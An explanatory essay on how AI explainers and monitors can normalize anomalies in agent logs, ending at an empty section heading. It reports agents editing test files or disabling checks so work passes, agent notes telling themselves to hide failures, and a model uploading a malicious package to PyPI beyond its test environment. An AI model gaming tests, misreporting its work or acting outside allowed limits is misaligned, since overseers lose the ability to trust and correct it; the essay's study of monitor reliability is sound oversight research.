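# How AI explainers can normalize anomalies in the systems they describe

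## What an AI explainer does and how an anomaly can drop out of its account

An AI explainer is a language model used to describe, summarize or explain the behavior of another system, called the observed system. The observed system may be another language model, a piece of software, or an agent, which is a model that works through a task in a loop using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The overseer is the person or team who reads the explainer's account and uses it to decide what to do, such as accepting the agent's code or taking the agent out of service.

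People use AI explainers because the logs of AI systems have become too long to read. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" for any record of a system at work, including its instructions, replies, tool calls, error codes and chain of thought (the text a model writes while working toward an answer or action). When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025) searched its past evaluation logs for cheating, it could not feasibly read every transcript by hand, so it gave each one to three reviewer models, along with a list of known ways to cheat, and combined their scores. People then checked each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported, but CAISI warned that the tool could still have missed some. Because these checks start from the explainer's output, they cannot recover an event that the explainer left out.

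Several kinds of explainer are in use. Transcript summarizers, such as Transluce's Docent, condense a record for a human reader. Docent also clusters and searches agents' transcripts. Monitors read another system's output or reasoning and judge whether it is acceptable. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that people at OpenAI see only the coding-agent interactions that a monitor flags as problematic. Auditing agents probe a model for deception or hidden goals. *ANCHOR* (2026) recounts that researchers used them on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before its release. Other explainers put into words a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Anthropic used this method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

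### Anomalies, flags and normalizing

An anomaly is evidence that differs from what a system should produce if it works the way its observers believe. This depends on what they believe, so the same log line can be an anomaly to one team and routine to another that knows the system better. Engineers use the word in nearly the same way. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, describes anomaly detection as the search for "unexpected or undesired" patterns of behavior.

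Unexpected behavior is different from undesired behavior, and *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continual risk monitoring, illustrates this with a worked example. A system that answers questions about drug interactions has a record of cautious replies, with hedges, citations or a referral to a clinician, so the method predicts another cautious reply with probability 0.96. The system then gives a confident answer with no source or referral, a type of reply to which the method had assigned a probability of 0.04. The reply is surprising, but someone still has to check whether it is harmful.

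Flagging an anomaly means saying explicitly that it is unexpected and may need attention. Normalizing it means presenting it as expected, harmless or already accounted for, without evidence that it is. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, used the same terms to classify what three small language models wrote after one of their repeated calls to a tool returned an invalid result. A reply counted as flagging if it called the discrepancy unusual, and as normalizing if it described the discrepancy and then declared the result valid or in line with expectations. Replies that did both counted as mixed. Mao's criteria omit the condition about evidence and did not need it, because Mao had planted the failures and knew that each was real. The definition here includes it because an overseer does not have that knowledge.

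### An invented example

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a date error in its billing program. The program's automated tests take about 40 seconds to run, and three fail because of the error. The agent changes a few lines of the program and reruns the tests, but the same three fail. It then edits the file that defines what counts as a pass. On the next run, all the tests pass in 0.01 seconds. An explainer reads the log and tells the overseer that the agent "fixed the test configuration".

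The log contains two anomalies. An agent repairing billing code has no obvious reason to change the standard for passing, and a test suite that needs 40 seconds should not finish in 0.01 seconds unless most of it did not run.

Real agents do similar things. On a benchmark of real software bugs, CAISI found OpenAI's o4-mini disabling a check in the code instead of fixing the fault that triggered it. Five models edited test files on the same benchmark, sometimes to change the expected output or skip failing tests. Those edits didn't raise their scores because the scoring system restores the test files before grading, a safeguard the company in the example lacks.

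### Four places to lose it

To tell the overseer about an anomaly in the log, the explainer must notice it, call it unusual, avoid giving it a harmless cause that the evidence does not support, and include it in the report.

Here, "notice" means only that the event appears somewhere in the text the explainer produces, including its chain of thought. An explainer that failed at this step might write, "The agent corrected the date handling and reran the tests, which pass," without mentioning the edited file or the run time anywhere. Such omissions are more likely when the transcript is long. Dubois and colleagues advise analysts to split long transcripts because automated reviewers often struggle with long material.

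An explainer can also notice the event and report it without calling it unusual: "The agent edited the file that defines a passing test. All tests then passed in 0.01 seconds." Both sentences are accurate. An overseer who knows that the tests normally take 40 seconds may well notice the problem, but one with fifty such accounts to read probably won't, because the wording doesn't flag it. If the explainer adds "as expected", it is normalizing the event, not just failing to flag it.

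At the third step, the explainer supplies a harmless cause that the evidence does not support. "Fixed the test configuration" implies that the configuration was broken, but the log contains no sign of that. "The run was fast because the results were cached" would have the same flaw if the log showed no cache. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) includes instructions that guard against the opposite error, reporting a failure without enough support. A model that reads agents' sessions must quote the record for any failure it reports, and must keep its stated confidence below 0.7 when the finding rests mainly on its own idea of what should have happened. An explanation that clears the agent needs the same discipline, and "fixed" would not pass because the log contains nothing to quote in support of it.

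The format of a summary can make this kind of loss more likely. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that helps people find odd behavior in large collections of agent logs. A language model first summarizes each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for the inferred motive, beginning with "For". The model therefore gives every action a purpose, even when the log doesn't show one. For the edited file, it could write "For correcting test settings", which would not alert a reader the way "For making failing tests pass" would.

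Finally, the explainer may notice an anomaly in its reasoning but leave it out of the report. It might note in its chain of thought that 0.01 seconds is too fast and that the tests may not have run, yet tell the overseer only "All tests pass." A word limit can be enough to cause this. The *Hodoscope* instructions tell the summarizing model not to repeat the content of successful output, so its summary of a run that passes in 0.01 seconds would probably mention only that the run passed. This is sensible for Zhong and colleagues' purposes, since they wrote the summaries to group similar actions together and reviewers can easily open the raw log. In one of their three test collections, a reviewer using the summaries reached the first confirmed case of misbehavior at about the 3rd action inspected, compared with about the 31st without them. The same summaries would be risky if an overseer read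 nothing else.

One sentence can contain several of these losses. "Fixed the test configuration" gives an unsupported reason for the edit and omits the run time, and the overseer cannot tell whether the explainer missed the run time or noticed it and left it out. The right repair depends on which happened, because shorter transcripts may help a model that overlooks events but do little for one that notices an event and describes it as a fix.

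### Lying, ignorance and honest reassurance

An explainer that normalizes an anomaly is not necessarily lying. Lying requires an aim to mislead, and evidence of that aim would be something like a chain of thought in which the explainer concludes that the agent disabled the tests, then decides to call it a fix so that nobody looks. Agents do write roughly this kind of text when they summarize their own work. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) cites an OpenAI report on the notes that agents write to themselves partway through a long task. Instructions to hide failures, or to invent missing data without disclosing it, appeared in 2.15% of the notes from one model in training and 0.27% of those from another.

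*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* tested small models on record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks with no attacker involved. In 1.2–2.4% of their readable summaries, the models wrote restrictions that the record contradicted. In one case, a model turned a rejected request into a standing rule that such requests needed approval. An explainer could normalize an anomaly in the same way, by writing an unsupported sentence that serves no visible purpose. This is an inference from agents describing themselves, since the study did not look at models describing other systems.

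Ignorance is harder to separate from normalizing. If the log in the invented example had recorded no run times, an explainer that failed to mention them would not have normalized anything. Zhong and colleagues report a real borderline case. An agent working on a software benchmark had searched the project's version history, which contained the official solution. When they showed that action to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether anything about it was suspicious, the model called it "a routine investigation step". Once they described the known exploit, the same model flagged the action at once. Searching the version history is routine in ordinary debugging, and the model had not been told that this history contained the answer, so its first response may not have been normalizing, although the word "routine" did offer unchecked reassurance. With a single transcript and a single judge, the case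 shows only that a model can fail to flag an exploit it has not been told about.

Other oddities are harmless. Suppose the explainer opens the edited file, finds that the agent only restored a line that a colleague had deleted by mistake, and quotes a log entry showing that the test results came from a cache. It can then report that nothing is wrong, which is useful for the overseer to know. Zhong and colleagues say more generally that many distinctive patterns in agents' behavior reflect legitimate differences in strategy.

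Calling an anomaly harmless is a finding only if the explainer has evidence for it. Without evidence, it is normalizing, even if the anomaly turns out to be harmless. The physicist Richard Muller once remarked that a scientist who dismisses every claim of a great new discovery out of hand will be right 95% of the time. An explainer that called every anomaly harmless might be right about as often, but it would be useless to an overseer, who needs it to identify the remaining cases.

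### How people respond to anomalous data

Muller's remark comes from *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993), which examines how scientists and science students respond to data that contradict a theory they hold. Chinn and Brewer drew on the history of science and on experiments in psychology and education to list seven responses. The right-hand column of the table applies each response to the invented example, where the threatened theory is "the agent repaired the date error".

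| Response | What the person does | What an explainer might write |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Does not even explain the data away | "The error is repaired and the tests pass." |
| Reject | Gives a reason to disbelieve the data | "The 0.01-second figure is a logging fault." |
| Exclude | Treats the data as outside the theory's domain | "Test timing is a matter for the infrastructure team." |
| Hold in abeyance | Keeps the theory and leaves the data for later | "The repair looks sound; the run time is still unexplained." |
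| Reinterpret | Accepts the data and explains them within the theory | "The agent fixed the test configuration." |
| Change the theory at its edges | Amends a minor belief and keeps the core | "The agent repaired the error, though it was careless with a settings file." |
| Change the theory | Gives up a core belief | "The agent changed what counts as passing; the error may remain." |

The responses on the list differ in whether a person believes the data, whether and how they explain them, and whether they change the theory. In reinterpretation, a person believes the data and explains them without changing the theory. Chinn and Brewer's examples show that this can take little effort. A six-year-old who expected one pan of a balance to sink saw both stay level and decided that the weights must be too light. A student who read evidence against the theory that a meteor caused a mass extinction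 wrote that the evidence "further proves" the theory, and rated their belief in it higher than before.

Rejecting the data can protect a theory just as well. In one study that Chinn and Brewer cite, 45% of undergraduates whose correct laboratory results contradicted their expectations said the results were wrong, and nearly half of those students gave only a vague reason or none. In another, the experimenter told people that any result had a 20% chance of being wrong, and they often assumed that the wrong results were the ones against their hypothesis. Software tests also sometimes fail without a real fault, so "probably a glitch" is always an available explanation. An explainer that used it without checking would be normalizing the anomaly by rejection.

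Holding the data in abeyance, by contrast, leaves the theory in place but still lets the overseer learn that something is unexplained. Saying that one is unsure whether the data are valid has the same effect. *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (Chinn and Brewer, 1998) found general support for the seven original categories and added this response as an eighth. An explainer can therefore be useful without concluding that the agent cheated, for example by saying that it cannot account for the run time.

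The list describes people, who have their own theories to defend. Sorting an explainer's sentences by it does not show that a similar process produced them. The same caution applies to three other terms from research on human reasoning. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument or a piece of evidence by how believable its conclusion is, which would favor "fixed" where agents usually do fix things. Confabulation is a sincere-seeming account of causes that has no basis in what happened, such as an explanation involving a cache that never existed. People show choice blindness when they fail to notice that someone has swapped their recorded choice for another, and they often then give reasons for the choice they did not make.

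## When what a model expects outweighs what it is shown

An explainer that has seen many coding sessions starts each new log with a prior, which is what it expects before looking at the evidence. No one could make sense of a log without one. It becomes a problem when the prior also determines what the evidence means, so that the explainer sees an edited test file as a repair because it expected a repair.

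Psychologists call this problem belief bias and have studied it mostly with syllogisms, short arguments made of two premises and a conclusion. A syllogism is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Validity doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is actually true, so a syllogism can be valid with a false conclusion or invalid with a true one.

### Belief bias in people

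Suppose that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although that conclusion is true. The premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette, in which case the conclusion would be false. They do imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe.

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave problems like this one to 24 students. They embedded each argument in a passage of about 80 words and told the students to assume that everything in it was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. When the conclusion was believable, the students accepted 92% of both the valid and the invalid arguments. When it was unbelievable, they accepted 46% of the valid arguments and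 8% of the invalid ones. In two further experiments, one of which stressed logical necessity more heavily in its instructions, the effects of belief were smaller but still large.

Evans and colleagues also recorded the students' explanations, which bear more directly on explainers. Students who wrongly rejected a valid but unbelievable conclusion brought in irrelevant information 63% of the time, compared with 26% for those who accepted it. Only about a quarter of the think-aloud recordings showed students going from the premises to the conclusion. In many, students mentioned the conclusion but never the premises. Evans and colleagues concluded that some explanations were rationalizations of answers that belief had already settled, while others reflected real reasoning.

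In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations for why belief mattered more for invalid arguments. According to the "selective scrutiny" account, people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. According to the "misinterpreted necessity" account, people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, and may accept one because the premises do not rule it out.

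An explainer could go wrong in a different way under each account. Under selective scrutiny, it would read a log closely only when the outcome looked bad, so it would not closely read a run in which all the tests passed. Asking for closer reading would help. Under misinterpreted necessity, it would read the whole log but accept a harmless story because nothing in the log contradicted it, without checking whether anything supported it. Asking for quoted support would help. The students' recordings only weakly supported selective scrutiny: 43% mentioned the conclusion alone when it was believable and 38% when it was not, a difference too small to account for the effect.

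### Belief bias in language models

Language models show a version of the same bias, though its size is hard to estimate. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) gave 14 models 160 syllogisms and compared their accuracy when logic and believability agreed with their accuracy when the two conflicted. Twelve of the models did better when the two agreed, and the average gap across all 14 was 10.8 percentage points. For the four most accurate models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap was under 2 points.

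The average is a poor measure of belief bias, however. Poddar and colleagues included many syllogisms built from nonsense words and grouped them with the unbelievable ones. As a result, most of the problems where logic and belief "agreed" were invalid, and most of those where they "conflicted" were valid. A model that answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 78% where they agreed and 26% where they conflicted. Llama 3.2 3B, which had the largest gap (82% against 35%), accepted only 16% of the valid syllogisms. Its gap may reflect a habit of answering "incorrect" more than it reflects belief bias.

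Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used a measure that does not have this problem. They calculated how much a plausible conclusion helps a model on valid arguments and how much it hurts on invalid ones, then averaged the two. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that judges validity purely by plausibility scores 1. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, scored 0.35 when it answered immediately and 0.10 when it wrote a chain of thought first. The table shows its answers beside the students', but the syllogisms differed, so only the general pattern is comparable.

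| Conclusions accepted as valid (%) | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 students | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 64 students | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 32 students, stricter instructions | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, answering at once | 100 | 61 | 33 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with a chain of thought | 99 | 93 | 13 | 0 |

To look for a cause, Bertolazzi and colleagues examined the models' activations just before the answer. They averaged the activations from cases where a model answered "valid" and subtracted the average from cases where it answered "invalid". The result is a direction in activation space that runs from "invalid" to "valid". They did the same for single statements that the model judged true or false. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction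 and 0 means unrelated. Directions for other yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a request is harmful, had little similarity to the one for validity.

They then used steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations as it runs, to test whether the overlap affects answers. Adding or subtracting the true–false direction in certain late layers flipped many of the model's judgments about validity, and the valid–invalid direction likewise flipped judgments about truth. These models seem to represent validity and truth with partly the same internal signal. Another steering vector, built from the difference between the two tasks, cut Qwen2.5-32B's score on the bias measure from 0.35 to 0.07 and left its accuracy almost unchanged.

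Steering works better on some models than on others. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested it on eight small open models. When the models answered without worked examples, a fixed adjustment helped six of them but not the other two. A method that chose the direction of the adjustment separately for each argument reduced the bias in models that had not responded to the fixed one, and raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

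It is still unclear why a chain of thought helps. Bertolazzi and colleagues found the directions for truth and validity just as similar when the models reasoned in writing, even though the bias was much smaller. They suspect the overlap comes from training text, in which most valid arguments also have true premises. If so, an explainer might have a similar problem with logs, since agents that reported success had probably succeeded in most of the logs it has seen, but none of these studies tested this.

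### Changing the data under an AI scientist

The strongest models hardly show belief bias on syllogisms, but a syllogism is short and clearly a logic problem. An AI scientist's task is closer to an explainer's. The agent receives a dataset and a question, writes and runs its own analysis, and returns an answer. Benchmarks usually grade that answer against a key, on the assumption that an agent with the right answer got it from the data. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested this assumption by changing the data.

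One of their questions asks which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in human hamstring tendon. The key is PECAM1, a well-known marker. Zhang and Li made three new versions of the data:

- In the intact version, they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed identifiers, which leaves the evidence as it was.
- In the withdrawn version, they deleted PECAM1 from every file, so the data can no longer settle the question.
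- In the reversed version, they swapped the values for PECAM1 with those for PAX7, a marker of muscle stem cells, so the data now support PAX7.

For each question, the researchers chose in advance a statistic that shows which answer the data support, and they recomputed it on every file to confirm the edit. They also had to clean the files' metadata, because one agent had discovered a swap during development by reading a file name left inside a compressed file.

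Each agent worked on each version in a fresh session. Invariance is the share of cases in which an agent's answer stays the same on intact data. Responsiveness is how often the agent reacts properly when the evidence changes. On withdrawn data, it should change its answer or say that the data is insufficient to decide, and on reversed data, it should switch to the newly supported answer. Evidence-grounded accuracy counts a correct answer on the original data only if the agent also reacted properly to both the withdrawn and the reversed versions.

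On the tendon question, accuracy was much higher than evidence-grounded accuracy. All 16 runs answered PECAM1 on the original data, so accuracy was 100%. Five switched to PAX7 after the swap. Only three of those five had also said, when PECAM1 was missing, that the data were insufficient to answer the question, so evidence-grounded accuracy was 3 out of 16, or 19%. An agent running Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that PECAM1 was not in the gene list but chose it anyway as "the only option left".

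Agents running three Claude models answered 18 questions from published single-cell studies with 95% accuracy, and with 83% accuracy when given no data. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Chance variation does not explain the drop, because answers on intact data matched the originals 98% of the time, as often as two runs on identical data matched each other.

When the data were withdrawn, the agents said in only 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they gave the old answer anyway. But they had to pick one of four options, and ruling out the other three is a reasonable way to choose. Reversed data are a stricter test because they do support an answer. The agents followed the reversed data in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%.

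To test whether the agents' knowledge of biology was interfering with their answers, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten questions with a meaningless code. The evidence stayed the same, but the agents could no longer recognize the genes.

| Claude agents, ten gene questions (%) | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original data | 94 | 91 |
| Correct with no data | 87 | 27 |
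| Followed the reversed data | 58 | 93 |
| Credit for the old answer on withdrawn data | 79 | 52 |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39 | 69 |

This is the best evidence in the study that a prior can outweigh data. The agents were almost as accurate with the names hidden, so they could do the analysis. They also followed the reversed evidence far more often when the names were hidden. Hiding names removes other cues too, as Zhang and Li acknowledge, so competition from prior knowledge may not fully explain the difference. The experiment also covers only ten questions.

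High accuracy did not mean that an agent's answers were grounded in the evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 answered every original question correctly but had an evidence-grounded accuracy of 31%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 87% accurate and had an evidence-grounded accuracy of 56%. Haiku's lead came partly from cases where it changed its answer after data was withdrawn but didn't say that anything was missing. When Zhang and Li required agents to say explicitly that data was missing, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

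### Judges that reward the expected answer

Zhang and Li then asked whether graders would notice. They took pairs of runs on reversed data, one that followed the data and one that did not, and calculated how often the run that followed the data scored higher. A grader that always scored that run higher would get 1, and one with no preference would get 0.5. The benchmark's own scoring got 0.11 because it still used the original key. A judge running Claude Opus 5.5, which read the question, the key and a condensed record of the agent's work, got 0.12, and a judge running GPT-5.6-Sol got 0.10.

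The judges are the part of the study most like explainers, because they read and assessed another system's record. They could see agents' remarks about missing evidence but still graded by the answer they had been given to expect. Their instructions encouraged this, since Zhang and Li supplied the answer key and did not tell the judges that anyone might have edited the data. An overseer who tells an explainer "this agent was repairing a date error" may unintentionally set a similar expectation.

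Several changes helped with part of the problem. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", agents chose it in 57% of runs on withdrawn data and never on the original data. Credit for the old answer on withdrawn data fell from 77% to 31%. The option made little difference on reversed data, where an answer was available.

Zhang and Li added an instruction telling the judges to give a low score to any answer that the agent's own analysis did not support, even if it matched the key. The Opus judge's score rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and the GPT judge's from 0.10 to 0.73. Both judges still gave some undeserved credit when the evidence was missing.

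No single repair covered every failure, so Zhang and Li used a different one for four synthetic genetics problems, where agents' estimates were often too inaccurate to earn any credit. They checked whether an answer changed with the true value. In one problem, swapping the patient and control groups changed the true value from 2.40 to −2.40, and an agent's estimate changed from 1.87 to −1.87. The official grader gave the agent zero both times, even though its estimate had reversed exactly as the true value did.

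### When distrusting the data is right

An obvious objection is that a good scientist should suspect a file that contradicts established biology, because the biology rests on far more evidence. One agent in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, did so and was right. Zhang and Li had moved the values for RHO, a gene typical of the eye's rod cells, into cone cells. The agent found RHO highest in cones, wrote that the column "looks mis-annotated", and answered "rods" from what it knew of biology.

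Zhang and Li reply that in most runs where the agents kept the old answer, they never mentioned a conflict. A scientist who distrusts a result says so. Zhang and Li add that the agents followed biologically ordinary reversals, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often (67%). The agents did express some doubt when asked. Each had to rate how well the data supported its answer, and the agents claimed full support in only 13% of the runs where they kept the old answer, compared with 84% of those where they followed the reversal.

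The reply is a good argument against leaving the conflict with the data unmentioned, but it doesn't show that keeping the old answer was always wrong. Sonnet's account of the rod cells would serve an overseer well because it states what the data show, why the agent doubts them and what the answer is based on. If Sonnet had given the same answer without mentioning the conflict, it would have normalized the anomaly.

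### The likeliest story and the one worth reporting

A small calculation shows why an explainer needs to report more than its best guess. Suppose that in one coding session out of 1,000 the agent tampers with the tests, so the odds of tampering are 1 to 999 before anyone looks at the log. The log then shows an edited test file and a run that took 0.01 seconds. Suppose this evidence is 200 times likelier if the agent tampered than if it did not. Bayes' rule says to multiply the prior odds by that factor:

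- The odds of tampering become 200 to 999.
- The probability is 200 divided by 1,199, or about 17%.

The harmless story is still about five times as likely as tampering. An explainer that reports only the most likely story will say that the agent fixed the configuration, and it will be right in 83% of such sessions. But 100 of every 100,000 sessions involve tampering. If all 100 show the evidence, and one honest session in 200 shows it too, about 600 sessions will look like this one. The explainer will give the same reassurance for all 600, so the overseer won't hear about any of the 100 cases of tampering.

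Whether to flag something depends on the consequences of a mistake. At a 17% chance of tampering, checking is worthwhile if a missed case would take more than about six times as much work to fix as the check itself. Opening one file takes a few minutes, and correcting wrong bills sent to customers could take weeks, so a flag is clearly warranted.

If the explainer underweights the evidence and treats it as only 20 times as likely under tampering as under honest work, the odds become 20 to 999 and the probability about 2%. An explainer told to flag anything above 5% would have flagged the case at 17% but would not flag it now. Belief bias would have this effect because it counts the explainer's expectation of honest work twice, once in the prior odds and again by making the evidence look weaker.

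The numbers are invented, and real logs rarely come with such figures, but the calculation separates two faults that need different repairs. Steering or better training might restore the factor of 200. That would not help an overseer whose explainer reports only the most probable explanation, because even an unbiased explainer that reports this way hides the anomaly.

### Models that took the internet for a simulation

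In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. At one point it wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", but one action later it concluded the internet was probably simulated.

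Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence. It showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident, without the rest of the session, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as real. In its reasoning during the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated about 1% as real, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the rest. The gap was smaller for an internal research model during a stretch when it was testing whether its internet was real. Separate copies classified 66% of that evidence as real, compared with 31% in the original reasoning.

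Part of such a gap is reasonable. Each copy saw only one output, whereas the original model's instructions gave it reason to expect a simulation. But that expectation should weaken as evidence accumulates. Suppose the model began with odds of 999 to 1 in favor of a simulation. Ten independent outputs, each only twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, would bring the odds to about even. The outputs in the incident were not independent, so the odds should have shifted more slowly than this, but the session ran to 1,881 actions.

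Expectation was probably only one cause. When Anthropic replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to the upload and added signs that the internet was real, the model said the internet was real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%. It still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of them. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it 90% of the time if it came last, but only 40% of the time if three of the model's own turns followed. Anthropic suspects that the model's momentum on its chosen course helped bias its reading of new evidence.

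These models were trying to finish a task, and calling the internet a simulation let them continue. An explainer describing someone else's session has no such task to finish, so we can't use these incidents to estimate how often explainers misread evidence. They do show that a capable model may recognize a piece of evidence in isolation but misread it in the middle of a long story.

People can also settle on the innocent explanation too early. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) attributed the attacks mainly to operational failures and to models that believed their targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said.

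The tendency seems to respond to training. A model graded responses to simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. A version of Mythos 5 trained more on tasks that teach appropriate boundaries averaged 2.8. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

### A prediction that could fail

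If belief bias contributes to normalizing, explainers should normalize more often when they have a stronger prior that the observed system behaves well. Researchers could test this by giving every explainer the same log, with a planted anomaly, and varying only the description of the agent's record. They would tell some explainers that the agent had tampered with tests in one of every ten past sessions, and tell others that it had done so in one of every 1,000.

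An explainer should be less suspicious of the agent with the better record. If the evidence is 200 times more likely under tampering, the probability of tampering is about 96% for the agent with the bad record and 17% for the one with the good record. Both are high enough that an unbiased explainer with a sensible reporting rule would flag the anomaly. If explainers normalized it more often for the agent with the good record, their prior would be causing them to leave out something the overseer needed to know. A second version could copy the gene-name experiment by replacing the names of the agent and its tools with meaningless codes.

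The prediction might well be wrong. In Zhang and Li's study, agents followed reversed data in 62% of runs where they had known the answer without data, and in 57% of the others. A strong prior should have produced the opposite pattern. The comparison is rough because the questions differed in many other ways, but it is a reason not to assume the prediction is right. If the rate of normalizing stayed flat as the agent's record improved, long logs, word limits or a learned habit of reassurance would be more likely causes, and hiding the agent's reputation from the explainer would not help.

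## Describing an anomaly correctly and still calling it normal

An explainer can recount an event from the log alone, but it needs some idea of what should have happened before it can call the event unusual. The 0.01-second test run in the invented example looks wrong only to a reader who knows how long the tests normally take.

An explainer that describes an odd event without flagging it may be unable to recognize that the event is odd, or it may be able to but not do so when asked for a plain description. A better question may be enough to fix the second problem, but the first calls for a better model.

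### A tool that almost never fails

The most direct evidence comes from Mao's experiment, in which three small open models (Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) usually had to explain a tool's occasional failures. Mao set the failure rate at eight levels, from one call in five to one in 10,000. Mao hypothesized that the models would say more about a failure as failures became rarer and more surprising, until failures were so rare that the models treated them as noise.

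Each run had 50 calls, so at a failure rate of one in 1,000 it had about a 95% chance (0.999^50) of containing no failures. None of the 90 runs at the three rarest rates contained a failure, which on a graph looked much like the collapse Mao had predicted. Mao therefore repeated those runs with one guaranteed failure in each. In the repeated runs, the model first read a note saying that 1,000 to 10,000 earlier calls had succeeded, and then a block of written-out successful calls.

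In 18 of the 90 new runs, Mao never asked for an explanation and got only a stock acknowledgment. Mao sorted the replies from the other 72 into flagging, normalizing and mixed. In some of these runs, the model had to explain the failure at once. In others, it explained the failure several calls later, at the end of a batch, or in relation to the streak of successes before it. In half of the runs, Mao's program also notified the model of the failure at the time of the call.

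| When the model explained | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once, told of the failure (3 replies each) | 3 flag | 3 flag | 3 flag |
| At once, not told (3 replies each) | 2 normalize, 1 mixed | 2 flag, 1 mixed | 3 mixed |
| Later, in a batch or after a streak (18 replies each) | 17 normalize | 4 flag, 14 normalize or mixed | 18 normalize or mixed |

Qwen's normalizing replies described the invalid checksum, a short code that no longer matched the data it was supposed to verify, but then said that "no unusual events occurred" or that the result was consistent with expected behavior. Llama flagged the same discrepancy in two of its three replies.

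Half of the 18 replies in the bottom row of the table came from runs in which the program had reported the failure to the model, so Qwen must have normalized at least eight of the nine failures reported to it. Reporting the failure helped when the model had to explain it immediately, but did little for Qwen when the explanation came later, in a batch or framed by a streak of successes.

Longer replies were no more likely to flag a failure as anomalous. Models wrote more when they explained a whole batch at the end (32 to 43 words on average) than when they explained each failure immediately, yet Qwen still normalized nearly every time. An overseer would be misled by taking detail as a sign of vigilance, or by searching reports for words like "invalid" or "failed", since a normalizing reply can contain both words. Mao calls this a dissociation between recognition and engagement, meaning that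 how much a model writes about an event is separate from whether it treats the event as anomalous.

The original hypothesis found little support. Among models that had to explain immediately, replies were longest (28.4 words) at a failure rate of one in 20 and levelled off at 17 to 19 words at the rarest rates, but across 210 individual failures Mao could not distinguish this curve from a flat line. There was one hint that rarity matters for recognition. The share of these replies that used any failure-related language fell from almost 90% at the two most common rates to 42% at one in 1,000. We would expect this drop from belief bias, but the share rose again to 75% at the two rarest rates, so the evidence is weak.

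### How far to trust the result

The difference between Qwen and Llama when neither was told of a failure rests on three replies from each. If two flags fell at random among those six replies, both would land on Llama one time in five. The contrast between being told and not being told is much firmer, at nine flags out of nine against two out of nine, but it is less interesting because, as Mao points out, telling a model about the failure supplies the label and doesn't show that the model could have found it by itself.

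Mao alone classified the replies, and choosing between "mixed" and "normalize" took judgment. A second reader might have put some of Mistral's replies in the other category.

The instructions also pushed the models toward trust by presenting the tool as reliable and telling them not to recompute the checksum themselves. A person in that position might also write that the result was probably fine. Real explainers often have the opposite instruction, or at least have the log to consult. The models tested have seven or eight billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than the ones companies would normally choose to review an agent's work, and Mao makes no claim about larger ones.

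Despite these limits, the results show that a model can describe a discrepancy and offer reassurance about it in the same short reply. Qwen did so in 19 of 24 replies. The models were explaining a tool they were using, which is close to an explainer's job, so applying these results to explainers takes less inference than applying most research on reasoning.

### Having the evidence without the diagnosis

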